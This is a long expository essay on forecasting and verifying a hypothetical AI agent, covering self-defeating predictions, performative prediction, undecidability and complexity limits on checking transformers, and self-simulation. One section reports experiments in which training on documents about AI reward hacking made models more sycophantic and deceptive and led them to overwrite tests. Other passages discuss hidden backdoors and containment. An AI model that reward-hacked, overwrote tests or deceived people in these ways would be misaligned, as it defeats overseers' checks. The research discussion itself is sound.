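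A graph with a sudden jump may not cross the diagonal. Suppose M deletes the log with probability 0.8 if the announced figure is below 0.5, and with probability 0.2 otherwise. The graph then has two level pieces, at 0.8 over the left half and at 0.2 over the right half, and the diagonal passes through the gap between them. No announcement is correct. For example, announcing 0.3 makes the probability 0.8, and announcing 0.8 makes it 0.2. A deterministic contrarian has the same kind of graph, with pieces at heights 1 and 0, so F can't forecast it correctly even by announcing a probability.

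If the probability instead falls steeply but continuously from 0.8 to 0.2 as the announcement rises from 0.49 to 0.51, there is again a correct forecast, at 0.5. But a slightly different announcement would be far off, since announcing 0.505 would produce a probability of 0.35.

Scriven thought that a contrarian could defeat statistical forecasts as easily as exact ones, but the contrarian in his example fails to defeat a forecast of 50%. A person who learns that they are expected to choose from a certain half of the options r% of the time does so (100 − r)% of the time, so a forecast of 50% comes true. This reaction changes continuously with the forecast, and to defeat every forecast it would have to jump at some point.

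Strictly speaking, a language model does not react continuously to a forecast, because it reads digits and there is nothing between "56%" and "57%". This matters little if its reaction changes only slightly from one figure to the next. In the example, announcing 56% leads to a probability of 56.4%, so the forecast is correct to the nearest percent. But a model could treat a round number such as 50% as a warning threshold, and then there might be no forecast that is even nearly right.

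F may be unable to find a correct forecast even when one exists. Palacio-Vera stresses that the forecaster in the 1954 argument must know the whole reaction, including how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose M responds only half as strongly to F's forecast, so that R(p) = 0.9 − 0.3p. The correct forecast is now about 0.69. If F lacks this information and announces 0.5625, M deletes the log with a probability of 0.73. In economics, Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

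Palacio-Vera's own model has two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like customers in a bank run. If everybody is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even when no correct private forecast was available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weather forecaster who warns that a midnight tsunami will kill people on the shore. The warning draws spectators who want to see the wave, and some drown, so the forecast is correct even though the warning failed to keep people safe.

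### Retraining until the forecast fits

If F has no information about how M reacts, it can give M a forecast, observe the result, and give M that result as the next forecast. Starting from 0.9 in the first example, the forecasts would be 0.9, 0.36, 0.684, 0.49, 0.606 and so on. Each error is 0.6 times the size of the one before, so the forecasts approach 0.5625.

Machine learning has a general version of this procedure. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans changes how people fill in their applications, and so changes the data for its next model. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and ask when repeated retraining converges. A model is performatively stable if it is a fixed point of retraining, meaning that retraining it on the data it causes gives the same model. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that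 this approach assumes that people's data respond smoothly to changes in the model and doesn't model what people want.

The condition for convergence uses three numbers, which *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) sets out:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by a given amount.
- β, the smoothness, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. (The loss is the penalty for errors that training tries to minimize.)
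- γ, the strong convexity, is the least amount by which the loss curves upward around its minimum.

Retraining converges if εβ/γ < 1. For our forecaster, if the loss is the squared difference between p and the outcome (1 or 0), then β and γ are both 2. ε is 0.6 because the deletion probability changes 0.6 times as much as the announcement, so εβ/γ is 0.6 and the condition holds. Scriven's contrarian, who turns r into 100 − r, has an ε of 1, so the condition fails. If F starts at 90%, it will alternate between 90% and 10% forever, although 50% would be correct.

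Perdomo and colleagues proved that this bound is tight, and that a convex loss isn't enough to guarantee convergence unless it is strongly convex. A neural network's loss usually isn't convex in its parameters at all, but *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* proves convergence without convexity, under a somewhat different assumption about how the data respond. Jumps are harder to deal with. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), they are common in practice, can quickly destabilize retraining, and make convergence harder to prove.

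Game theory has a related result for forecasts shared by many players. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster consider players who all base their actions on a public prediction of what everyone will do. The prediction algorithm is weakly calibrated, which roughly means that its forecasts match the observed frequencies in the long run. The predictions are then often close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player would gain by departing alone, so players who see the forecast have little reason to deviate from it.

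### Why a reward for accuracy can fail

A forecaster rewarded for accuracy may not find the fixed point on its own, even when it has an exact model of how M will react.

Suppose F pays a penalty of (1 − p)² if M deletes the log and p² if M keeps it. This is the Brier score, an example of a proper scoring rule. When a forecast can't affect the outcome, F expects the smallest penalty if it reports what it really believes. When the forecast does affect the outcome, the expected penalty is

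R(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − R(p))p².

For R(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p, this comes to 0.9 − 2.4p + 2.2p², which is smallest at p = 0.545. But if F forecasts 0.545, M deletes the log with probability 0.573. F scores better with this slightly false forecast than with the true one, 0.5625.

The error is much larger if M tends to follow the forecast. Let R(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, so that the only correct forecast is 0.5, with an expected penalty of 0.25. If F announces 0, M deletes the log 10% of the time, and the expected penalty is 0.1. If F announces 1, M deletes it 90% of the time, and the expected penalty is again 0.1. Both forecasts are wrong, but they score better than the correct one because they make M more predictable. Since they score equally, the scoring does not favor announcing 0, which would usually save the log.

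Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues proved in 2023 that this happens quite generally. When a forecast can influence the outcome, the report with the best expected score usually differs from what the forecaster believes after making it. In the terms of performative prediction, F finds the performatively optimal forecast, which has the lowest loss after M reacts. This forecast can differ from the stable one.

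A change to the training method can remove the incentive. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* considers a system that reports the probability of a yes-or-no event. Training normally adjusts a forecast in the direction that improves its score. With a "stop-gradient", the calculation of that direction leaves out the forecast's effect on the event. If F announces 0.3 in the last example, M deletes the log with a probability of 0.34. Training treats 0.34 as fixed and moves the forecast up toward it. The forecast can settle only where it equals the resulting probability, which here is 0.5.

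If there are several fixed points, the starting point and the details of training determine which one F reaches. The post describes it as a safety advantage that F doesn't choose among them to serve a goal of its own. F could still end up at a fixed point where M usually deletes the log, unless the developers ensure that the only fixed point is a safe one.

### Forecasts in the training data

A model can also be exposed to forecasts about itself during training, before anyone gives it a task. Its training text includes articles and stories in which AI systems deceive people or escape control. If the model learns from them how an AI behaves, these predictions could help cause the behavior they describe.

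Hu and colleagues tested a version of this in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. The researchers used language models to help write two sets of synthetic documents, one describing Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking and the other describing it as not prone. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking. Models trained on the first set became more sycophantic, reasoned more deceptively and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests that checked their code. Further training of the kind developers use before release removed the most severe behavior.

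*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) examined pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied how much of the text discussed well-behaved or badly behaved AI. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models misbehave more often, while adding documents about aligned AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't eliminate them. A document about a well-behaved AI may also give the model an example to copy, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from prediction rather than imitation. The documents about Claude are better evidence on this point because they contained no demonstrations. In both experiments, the models behaved more like trackers than contrarians.

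## Does undecidability apply to a real neural network?

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever delete a log or harm anybody. Since 2021, several papers have concluded from this and related theorems that nobody can verify the safety of an advanced AI system. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls alignment (ensuring that AI systems act in accordance with human values) "not solvable". But M is one program with limited memory, so theorems about all programs may not apply to it.

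### From all programs to one

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) imagine a checker called Harm that determines whether running a program R on input D will harm humans. A perfect containment system would run R on D only when Harm outputs "no".

Alfonseca and colleagues prove that Harm can't exist with the same reduction that proves Rice's theorem, replacing "delete the log" with "harm humans". The proof shows that no checker is right about every program. To reach a conclusion about superintelligence, they also assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any Turing machine, and that its input, the state of the world, may contain any program. They therefore treat the question about this one machine as a question about all programs, and conclude that containment is incomputable.

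A few weeks later, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge objected to this step in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, which anybody can predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. CSER also objects to the added assumption. A person with pencil and paper could simulate any Turing machine, but people choose what to calculate for reasons, and designers could likewise build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

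CSER is right about Rice's theorem, but a question about a single fixed program can still be undecidable if it covers all of the program's possible inputs. Suppose M faithfully carries out the instruction "Run the attached script, and when it finishes, delete the old logs." Even though its owner knows exactly how M behaves, no method can tell, for every script, whether M will delete the logs. Such a method would also tell whether each script ever stops, which no method can do. The difficulty comes entirely from the scripts, and it disappears if M stops any script still running after an hour.

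Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment to the busy beaver problem, which asks how long a very simple machine with n internal states can run before it stops. No method solves the problem for every n. When they wrote, about 40 machines with five states were still unresolved. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, have since settled the five-state case. They determined whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops, and proved that the longest finite run takes 47,176,870 steps.

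So the problem's undecidability for general n didn't prevent a complete answer for n = 5, and Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledged that any given n may be decidable. But the answer for n = 5 was the first new value in over 40 years, and these machines are far simpler than any useful program. With six states, at least one machine runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before stopping.

### A finite system and 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts

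In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply Rice's theorem in a slightly different form. They assume that developers have a "judge", a program that accepts or rejects any output given the input that produced it. No method can tell, for every AI model, whether the judge would accept all of that model's outputs. They conclude that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties, and in particular systems that always halt, instead of trying to check an arbitrary finished system. They don't conclude that safe AI is impossible.

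They also point out that ordinary neural networks are a decidable case. A network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so it always halts. If its input is L bits long, a checker can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and show each output to the judge.

Melo and colleagues also say that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable. This is true only if the number of inputs is also finite. For any program a, we can write a new program that accepts a whole number n, runs a for n steps, and deletes the log if a has stopped by then. The new program halts on every input, but some input makes it delete the log exactly when a eventually stops, and whether a stops is undecidable.

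A deployed language model normally has both limits. Its context window holds a limited number of tokens, and the software cuts off its reply at a maximum length. Its weights are fixed, and it computes with fixed-width numbers. At temperature 0, a checker can run M on every prompt. If M samples its output, the checker can calculate the exact probability of each possible reply and add up the probabilities of those that delete the log. "Is there a prompt on which M deletes the log with a probability above one in a thousand?" is therefore decidable.

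Answering the question by testing every prompt is also infeasible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts that are 1,000 tokens long. Suppose each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe were a computer that tested 10¹⁸ prompts per second. After 10¹⁸ seconds, about twice the age of the universe, they would have tested 10¹¹⁶ prompts, or one in every 10⁴⁸⁸⁴. If the model samples its replies, there is even more to check, because each prompt has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible replies of the same length.

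M's whole server is finite too. A one-terabyte disk holds 8 trillion bits, so it has 2 to the power 8 trillion possible states. A machine with slightly more than twice the memory can check an isolated server by simulating it and counting its steps. Once the count exceeds the number of possible states, the server must be repeating itself, and the checker can stop. Memory therefore isn't the obstacle, contrary to Melo and colleagues' argument that checking a finite computer takes a much bigger one, which would need a bigger one still to check it, and so on. The limit on checking M is a resource limit, because the count would take longer than anyone could wait.

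### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and finite hardware

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that finiteness does not solve the problem even in principle. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. A structure is a collection of objects with relations between them, and a first-order sentence describes it with phrases like "for every object" and "there is an object".

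The proof turns each computer program into a sentence describing a complete run of that program on a grid, with time along one side and memory cells along the other, ending when the program stops. If the program stops, some finite grid fits the description. If it runs forever, no finite grid does, so the sentence's negation is true in every finite structure. A program that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would therefore identify every program that runs forever. No program can do that, because running forever isn't semi-decidable.

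Gumbau Mezquita interprets the structures as hardware configurations. Certifying a system on one finite configuration is decidable, but certifying systems across all finite configurations is not even semi-decidable. Restricting AI to finite machines that halt, as Melo and colleagues recommend, would then remove the difficulty for any single machine but not for the collection of all machines.

But "all finite configurations" sets no upper limit on size, and M runs on one server. Even the set of all computers that could fit on Earth is finite, so enumeration would work for it in principle. If a guarantee must cover every size, Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that works for all sentences, but a particular sentence may still be provable. For example, programmers can prove that a sorting program works on lists of any length.

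Gumbau Mezquita also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If a program can list a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, some true statements about arithmetic can't be proved from them. A verifier that relies on proofs from such axioms may therefore fail to certify some safe system. This can't happen with M's 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts, because a record of all the runs would be a proof, though one too long to write out.

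A better reason to ask for a guarantee without a size limit, from Gumbau Mezquita, is that an advanced AI may rewrite itself. Consider a rule that turns each program into its next version. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets some technical conditions, then no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether its next version will have the same safety status. This follows from applying Rice's theorem to the property of keeping one's safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing what it computes, and that such a system is no longer general.

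M's log can stay safe even if M's behavior keeps changing. Suppose M rewrites its search routine every week but can't alter an outer layer of software that blocks every command affecting the log. The same updating rule might ruin some other program that lacks such a layer, which is all the theorem requires.

### Where undecidability returns

Language models are transformers, a kind of neural network in which a mechanism called attention lets each position in a text draw on information from other positions. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* whether a checker can determine, for any transformer, whether some input makes it output 1. This generalizes our earlier question, "Is there an x on which M deletes the log?"

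These results concern encoders, which read a text and give a single answer. For idealized encoders that accept texts of any length, the question is undecidable, even if the precision of the calculations, in bits, grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. It becomes decidable if either the text's length or the precision is fixed.

Encoder-decoder transformers also produce text, using the text produced so far as input. Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved in 2021 that these transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that they can simulate any Turing machine. Sälzer and colleagues left them out because Turing-completeness makes it easy to show that almost all questions of this kind are undecidable. The proof of Turing-completeness applies to an idealized transformer, with no limit on the length of its output or the precision of its numbers.

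Different idealizations give very different results. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study transformers that read a text once, where each attention step picks out exactly one position. No such transformer can tell, for every string of a's, whether its length is even. Whether a language model resembles a Turing machine therefore depends less on the network than on how much the surrounding software lets it write, store and reread.

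Developers often loosen these limits. They might let M reason for any number of steps, write and run scripts, save notes in files, and rent more storage when the disk is full. Melo and colleagues warn that a language model with a fixed cutoff may no longer be guaranteed to halt when a programmer runs it in a loop as an agent. If nothing limits the number of steps or the amount of storage, questions about such agents are undecidable in general. A limit on the whole loop makes them decidable again, but with the drawback just described.

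In an open environment, a forecaster may also lack part of M's input, which no amount of computing power would supply. For example, what M does next month may depend on an email that nobody has written yet. This problem is separate from undecidability, and the proof about Harm doesn't depend on it, since Harm receives the full state of the world as its input D.

### How hard is it to check a network?

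For finite systems, the relevant theory is computational complexity, which studies how the time or memory a problem requires grows with the problem's size. A method takes polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such a method can solve, and NP is the class for which such a method can check a proposed solution. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, and therefore that P differs from NP, but nobody has proved it.

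Großmann cites a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of networks made of ReLU units is NP-complete. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. The NP-complete problem 3-SAT helps explain why checking such a network is hard. It is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a formula makes all its clauses true, where a clause is something like "a or b or not c".

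Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For this clause, calculate s = a + b + (1 − c), which is 0 if the clause is false and at least 1 if it is true. Then

1 − ReLU(1 − s)

is 0 for a false clause and 1 for a true one. If there are m clauses, add up their m results, subtract m − 1, and apply one more ReLU. The network outputs 1 if every clause is true, and 0 otherwise. Anyone who could quickly find out whether such networks ever output 1 could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

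Engineers still verify networks, but they accept trade-offs. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of the field, a verifier should ideally be sound (never approve a faulty network), complete (approve every correct one) and reasonably fast. Recent tools often sacrifice completeness, so they fail to approve some correct networks. Bergsträßer and colleagues report substantial progress on feed-forward networks, which pass information through their layers in one direction without attention, but say that transformers "remain largely out of reach".

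Transformers are harder partly because their inputs can be so long. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct small transformers that accept only texts in which a counter goes up one at a time until it reaches its maximum. The transformers can check this because attention lets them compare each number with the one before. The size of the transformer grows only polynomially with a number n, but the shortest text it accepts has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols, which is over 4 billion for n = 5 and over 10¹⁹ for n = 6. If acceptance meant deleting the log, a tester who tried only shorter prompts would never see a deletion.

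They use this construction to prove that the question is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer with exponentially much memory can solve. Sälzer and colleagues have related results involving NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time. If prompts have a maximum length, the complexity depends on how that length is written, because a few digits can represent an enormous number of tokens.

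| What the checker looks for | Complexity | Could a polynomial-time method exist? |
|---|---|---|
| A bad input to a ReLU network | NP-complete | Only if P = NP |
| A bad prompt of at most n tokens, with n written as n strokes | NP-complete | Only if P = NP |
| A bad prompt of at most n tokens, with n written in digits | NEXPTIME-complete | No |
| A bad prompt of any length, with fixed-width numbers | NEXPTIME-hard | No |
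| A bad prompt of any length, if each attention step picks one position | EXPSPACE-complete | No |
| A bad prompt of any length, if precision grows with the text | Undecidable | No, and neither could a slower one |

The answer "No" is unconditional because it follows from hierarchy theorems, which prove that programs can solve more problems when they have more time or memory. Bergsträßer and colleagues also state that the EXPSPACE-complete problem takes doubly exponential time, but this claim depends on unproved assumptions.

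For a real model, the NP rows are the most relevant, even though their results are conditional. A context window of a million tokens can't hold the 4-billion-symbol texts that make the EXPSPACE-complete problem so hard. Real transformers also blend information from many positions, and Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open whether their succinctness results carry over to such models. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows across a whole family of networks and don't apply to a single network, so M could be much easier to check than the worst network of its size.

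### What the refuted hypothesis changes

Even if P differs from NP, 3-SAT might have a method that is slower than polynomial but much faster than trying every combination. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would rule this out. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes it as the claim that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. If the hypothesis holds, the ReLU construction implies that checking a network with n yes-or-no inputs also takes exponential time in n.

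AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a method that runs in time 2 to a power that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. The method also counts the solutions, and a computer can check a version of the result written in the proof language Lean.

The exponential lower bound for networks therefore no longer has support. The results in the table are unchanged, because none of them assumed the hypothesis and P versus NP is still open. Gumbau Mezquita draws a similar conclusion from a weaker assumption. He claims that some checks on a single finite system have no sub-exponential method if P differs from PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, but that assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods.

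The refutation doesn't make M any easier to check in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm doesn't beat exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a formula that long. A formula that describes M also needs variables for all of M's internal calculations, so a model with a trillion weights would need trillions of variables, while a prompt of 1,000 tokens is only about 16,600 bits. A method that is fast relative to the size of the formula could therefore still be slower than trying every prompt.

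### A general program or a lookup table?

Großmann bases the claim that alignment is "not solvable" on worst-case results by others, including those on Harm and on transformers, and offers no new theorem. The claim also rests on Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026), which argues that verifying an alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for Turing-complete architectures. Similarly, *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that for any efficient alignment method that preserves a system's abilities, somebody can construct a system with a hidden cryptographic backdoor that survives the method.

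Großmann accepts that such results don't make every restricted system hard to verify, but still defends worst-case analysis, arguing that a general guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases too. This argument confuses two kinds of generality. The theorems concern a method that covers every system, including systems designed to defeat it. M's owner wants a guarantee that covers every input to M, including the worst one, and proving it doesn't require a method that can handle backdoors in other systems.

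Those who think the theorems matter can reasonably reply that an open-ended agent is closer to a general program than to a lookup table. A laptop also has a finite number of states, but computer scientists model it as a Turing machine instead of listing those states, because that describes it better for almost every purpose. An agent that writes its own scripts, installs tools and keeps notes should be modeled the same way. Alfonseca and colleagues add that verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics or climate change.

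This reply is convincing about checkers that must handle any code an agent might write. No such checker can always give the correct verdict unless the code has a time limit, and even then checking may take an enormous amount of computation. The reply is weaker as an argument that nobody can verify a particular agent. M may be able to write any script, but its owner can let it run only the ones that a sound checker approves. The checker would reject some harmless scripts, and how much that matters depends on the job. Freeing up disk space probably doesn't require many programs that are hard to analyze.

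Trained networks could still be hard to verify for reasons unrelated to these theorems. CSER criticizes the impossibility argument but still expects complex programs to have unintended consequences, and calls this "a great potential source of risk". There may be a short proof that M never deletes the log without permission, or there may be none much shorter than a list of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ runs. Neither Rice's theorem nor any result in the table determines which.

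## Can a system know what it will do before it has done the computing?

Forecasting what M does on one input is much easier than checking M on 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs, because anyone with a copy of M can run it on that input and see what it does. But a forecast made this way takes as much computing as the action itself. If M makes the forecast on its own server, it will have done all the computing that determines its action before the forecast is ready. Several arguments seem to show that no method of forecasting can take less computing.

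### Self-simulation

Suppose M's owner adds an instruction: "Before you start, run a copy of yourself on this task and report what it does." Each copy receives the same instruction and starts another, so none of them ever looks at a file. The run never finishes. If it took N steps, simulating it would take at least N steps and printing the report at least one more, so N would have to be at least N + 1, which is impossible.

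The self-simulating program of Zhang and colleagues avoids this regress because it simulates only its first T steps. If T is a million and each simulated step takes ten real ones, the first copy simulates 100,000 steps of the second copy in its million steps. The second copy simulates 10,000 steps of the third, and so on down to the seventh copy, which runs for a single step. The simulation ends after about ten million steps and correctly describes what the program was doing at step one million, nine million steps earlier.

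Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, proves that some delay is unavoidable. He considers a small deterministic universe that consists of a computer and its surroundings. For any future time, some program makes the computer output the complete state of that universe at that time, including the computer's own memory. But the computer always finishes after that time. If it finished earlier, its memory at that time would have to contain a description of both the surroundings and that same memory, which would be longer than the memory itself.

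This argument is about length, so it applies only to complete descriptions. A program M can print the short forecast "M will keep the log" in its first line and stop in its second, so the forecast is both early and correct.

M's owner could also escape the regress by leaving the extra instruction out of the copy's input. The copy then finishes, but it shows what M would have done without the instruction. Wolpert similarly points out that a machine that reads its own description together with some input w computes what it would do if it had received w alone, which is not its actual input. The difference may be harmless when the task is freeing up disk space, but no theorem guarantees that.

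### A forecaster with a deadline

Turing's proof allows the forecaster unlimited time. To see what happens with a deadline, suppose F always answers within a million steps, whatever program it reads. Build the contrarian program C from this F as before. If getting its own text and acting on F's answer take 1,000 steps, C finishes within 1,001,000 steps, and F is wrong about it. In general, no F that always answers within t steps is right about every program that runs slightly longer than t. (The extra steps depend on the length of F's code, which C has to contain, but not on t.)

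Anyone can find out what C does by running it for 1,001,000 steps. A forecaster with a limit of two million steps could do the same, but it would fail on a new C built from that forecaster.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns turned this idea into the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. The theorem shows that programs can answer some questions in T² steps that no program can answer in T steps, where T is a time limit that grows with the length of the input. One such question is whether a program p outputs "yes" within T steps when it reads its own text. A slower program can answer by running p and counting the steps, which takes roughly T² steps in their construction. Suppose some program always answered within T steps. Swapping its two answers takes no extra time and gives a program g that outputs "yes" exactly when p doesn't output "yes" within T steps. When g reads its own text, it would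 have to output "yes" exactly when it doesn't, so no program can always answer within T steps.

The theorem applies to the number of steps a computation takes, not the time it takes to run them. An engineer whose server is ten times faster than M's can therefore run a copy of M and learn the outcome while M is still working. M can't get the same head start by running a copy on its own hardware.

### Lloyd's argument about decisions

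Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies the theorem to "deciders", which range from thermostats to people. Any general method for predicting what deciders will decide within time T must sometimes take longer than T. A decider that can simulate other deciders, itself included, can't always answer questions about its own decisions as quickly as it makes them. Lloyd thinks people feel free, even if their brains are deterministic, because they don't know what they will choose until they have gone through the process of deciding.

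The proof supports only a claim qualified by "sometimes", and Lloyd doesn't always include the qualifier. He writes that you "can't short cut the decision making process" and that predicting people's decisions takes at least as much effort, on average, as making them. The theorem proves that every fast forecaster gets some program wrong, but it doesn't establish anything about the average. As with Scriven's avoider, it also doesn't imply that a single program defeats every fast forecaster.

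Lloyd's appendix contains a good counterexample to the stronger claim. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu at length, felt that anything was possible, and always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife predicted his order every time, presumably without simulating his brain.

He also proposes a questionnaire for deciders, and concludes that anyone who reasons, can simulate themselves and claims to predict their own decisions must be lying. That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem rules out only a decider that can predict all of its own decisions in time.

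### Programs with and without shortcuts

A program might add up the whole numbers from 1 to n, one at a time, and delete the log if the total is even. For n = 1,000,000,000,000, it would perform a trillion additions. But the total is n(n + 1)/2, which is even whenever n or n + 1 is divisible by 4, and the last two digits of n are enough to check this. Here they are 00, so n is divisible by 4 and the program will delete the log.

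Other programs have no shortcut that works for all their inputs. One example is a program that reads any program text and runs it for T steps. A method that quickly predicted the result on every input would contradict the time hierarchy theorem. If M runs whatever scripts its users attach, no method can quickly predict what M will do for every script. A particular script may still be as easy to predict as the adding program.

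Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find its result is to go through essentially every step. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, contrast this with the orbits of gas planets, which astronomers predict well without tracking individual gas molecules. Wolfram gave examples but no exact definition. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed one, under which a function f is irreducible if every efficient program for f(n) essentially also has to compute f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n − 1). Krumm and Müller find it unclear how many functions meet this definition.

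They also make a related conjecture, that a general-purpose computer can reproduce the outputs of most programs only by simulating them step by step. They tried several ways to make this precise but could not settle it. So nobody has shown that a language model like M is irreducible. Its size doesn't prove it, because the adding program can also be made to run for as long as we like.

### How much a small model can guess

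Measurements are more informative here than theorems. Many companies speed up their language models with speculative decoding, in which a small, cheap "draft" model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses at once. If the large model always takes its most likely token, it accepts a guess that matches that token, as *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) explains. If it samples, the rule is subtler. Let p be the probability that the large model gives the guessed token, and q the probability that the draft model gives it. The software accepts the guess with probability

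min(1, p/q).

Suppose the next word must be "delete" or "keep". The large model gives "delete" a probability of 0.2, and the draft model gives it 0.5. The draft model proposes "delete" half the time, and the software accepts that proposal with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so "delete" appears 20% of the time. Whenever the software rejects "delete", it uses "keep" instead, so "keep" appears 80% of the time. A poor draft model causes more rejections and slows generation, but the output still has exactly the large model's probabilities.

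The acceptance rate therefore measures how predictable the large model is to a cheaper one. Sah (2026), in *Beneath the Tokens*, measured it for Gemma 4 E4B, a fairly small Google model, with a draft model that guessed two tokens at a time. The rates are medians:

| Task | First guess accepted | Both guesses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 74.3% | 62.8% |
| Reasoning | 84.5% | 73.2% |
| Calling a tool | 83.3% | 75.9% |

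The model produced text about twice as fast with the draft model as without it. Sah used only nine prompts, so the exact figures may not hold for other work, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that there are no shortcuts to a language model's output.

Still, guessing two tokens is much easier than forecasting a run. The draft model sees everything the large model has written so far, and the large model corrects it after every mistake. In plain text, once the first guess was right, the second was right about 85% of the time. At that rate, 100 right guesses in a row would happen about once in 11 million attempts. (A forecast about the log doesn't need M's exact words, which makes it easier than this.)

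The tokens that are easy to predict may also not be the ones we need to predict. *PARD-2* (2026) reports that acceptance rises strongly with the large model's own confidence. Once M has typed a command and half a file name, the rest is easy to guess. But when M is almost equally likely to delete or keep something, a draft model often gets the deciding word wrong.

A model can also act as its own draft model. Reasoning models write at length before they answer. In *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models*, Valluri, Nguyen and Grover (2026) had a model draft an answer from part of its reasoning while the reasoning continued. They then checked how much of the draft the same model accepted after it finished reasoning. On 100 tasks that each required a fairly long piece of code, Gemma 4 E4B accepted an average of 239 tokens before the first rejection, and Qwen3.5-4B accepted an average of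 275.

This comes close to a self-forecast made before the computing is done. If M were interrupted partway through its reasoning and asked for its answer, part of that answer would often appear in the final one. But code tends to open with predictable lines, so 239 matching tokens don't show that the model had already solved the problem. Valluri and colleagues also found that the early answer is useful only after a substantial share of the reasoning is done, and that it matches the final answer poorly on tasks where many wordings are acceptable. M would also have to finish reasoning to find out which part of the early answer was right.

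### Running a frozen copy

An engineer can find out exactly what M will do in a single run by giving a frozen copy of M the same input and the same seed, which is the starting number for the formula that generates the software's "random" numbers. The seed determines all of those numbers, so the copy samples the same way as M and produces the same output. This prediction takes as much computation as the run itself.

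To forecast M's output exactly, the copy needs the same arithmetic as M as well as the same weights. When Sah kept the prompts, seed and other settings fixed, the plain-text answers still varied in length between repetitions. Rounding is a likely cause. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different sums, and graphics chips don't always add in the same order. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can decide which is chosen, and the texts then diverge.

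The larger difficulty is that M's input grows during the run. When M lists the files, for example, the listing becomes part of its input. If a colleague saves a new file after the copy has finished, M's listing will differ from the copy's. A tool may also have changed in the meantime, or M may have notes from yesterday's job that the copy lacks. The copy still correctly shows what M would do in the copy's situation, but M is now in a different one.

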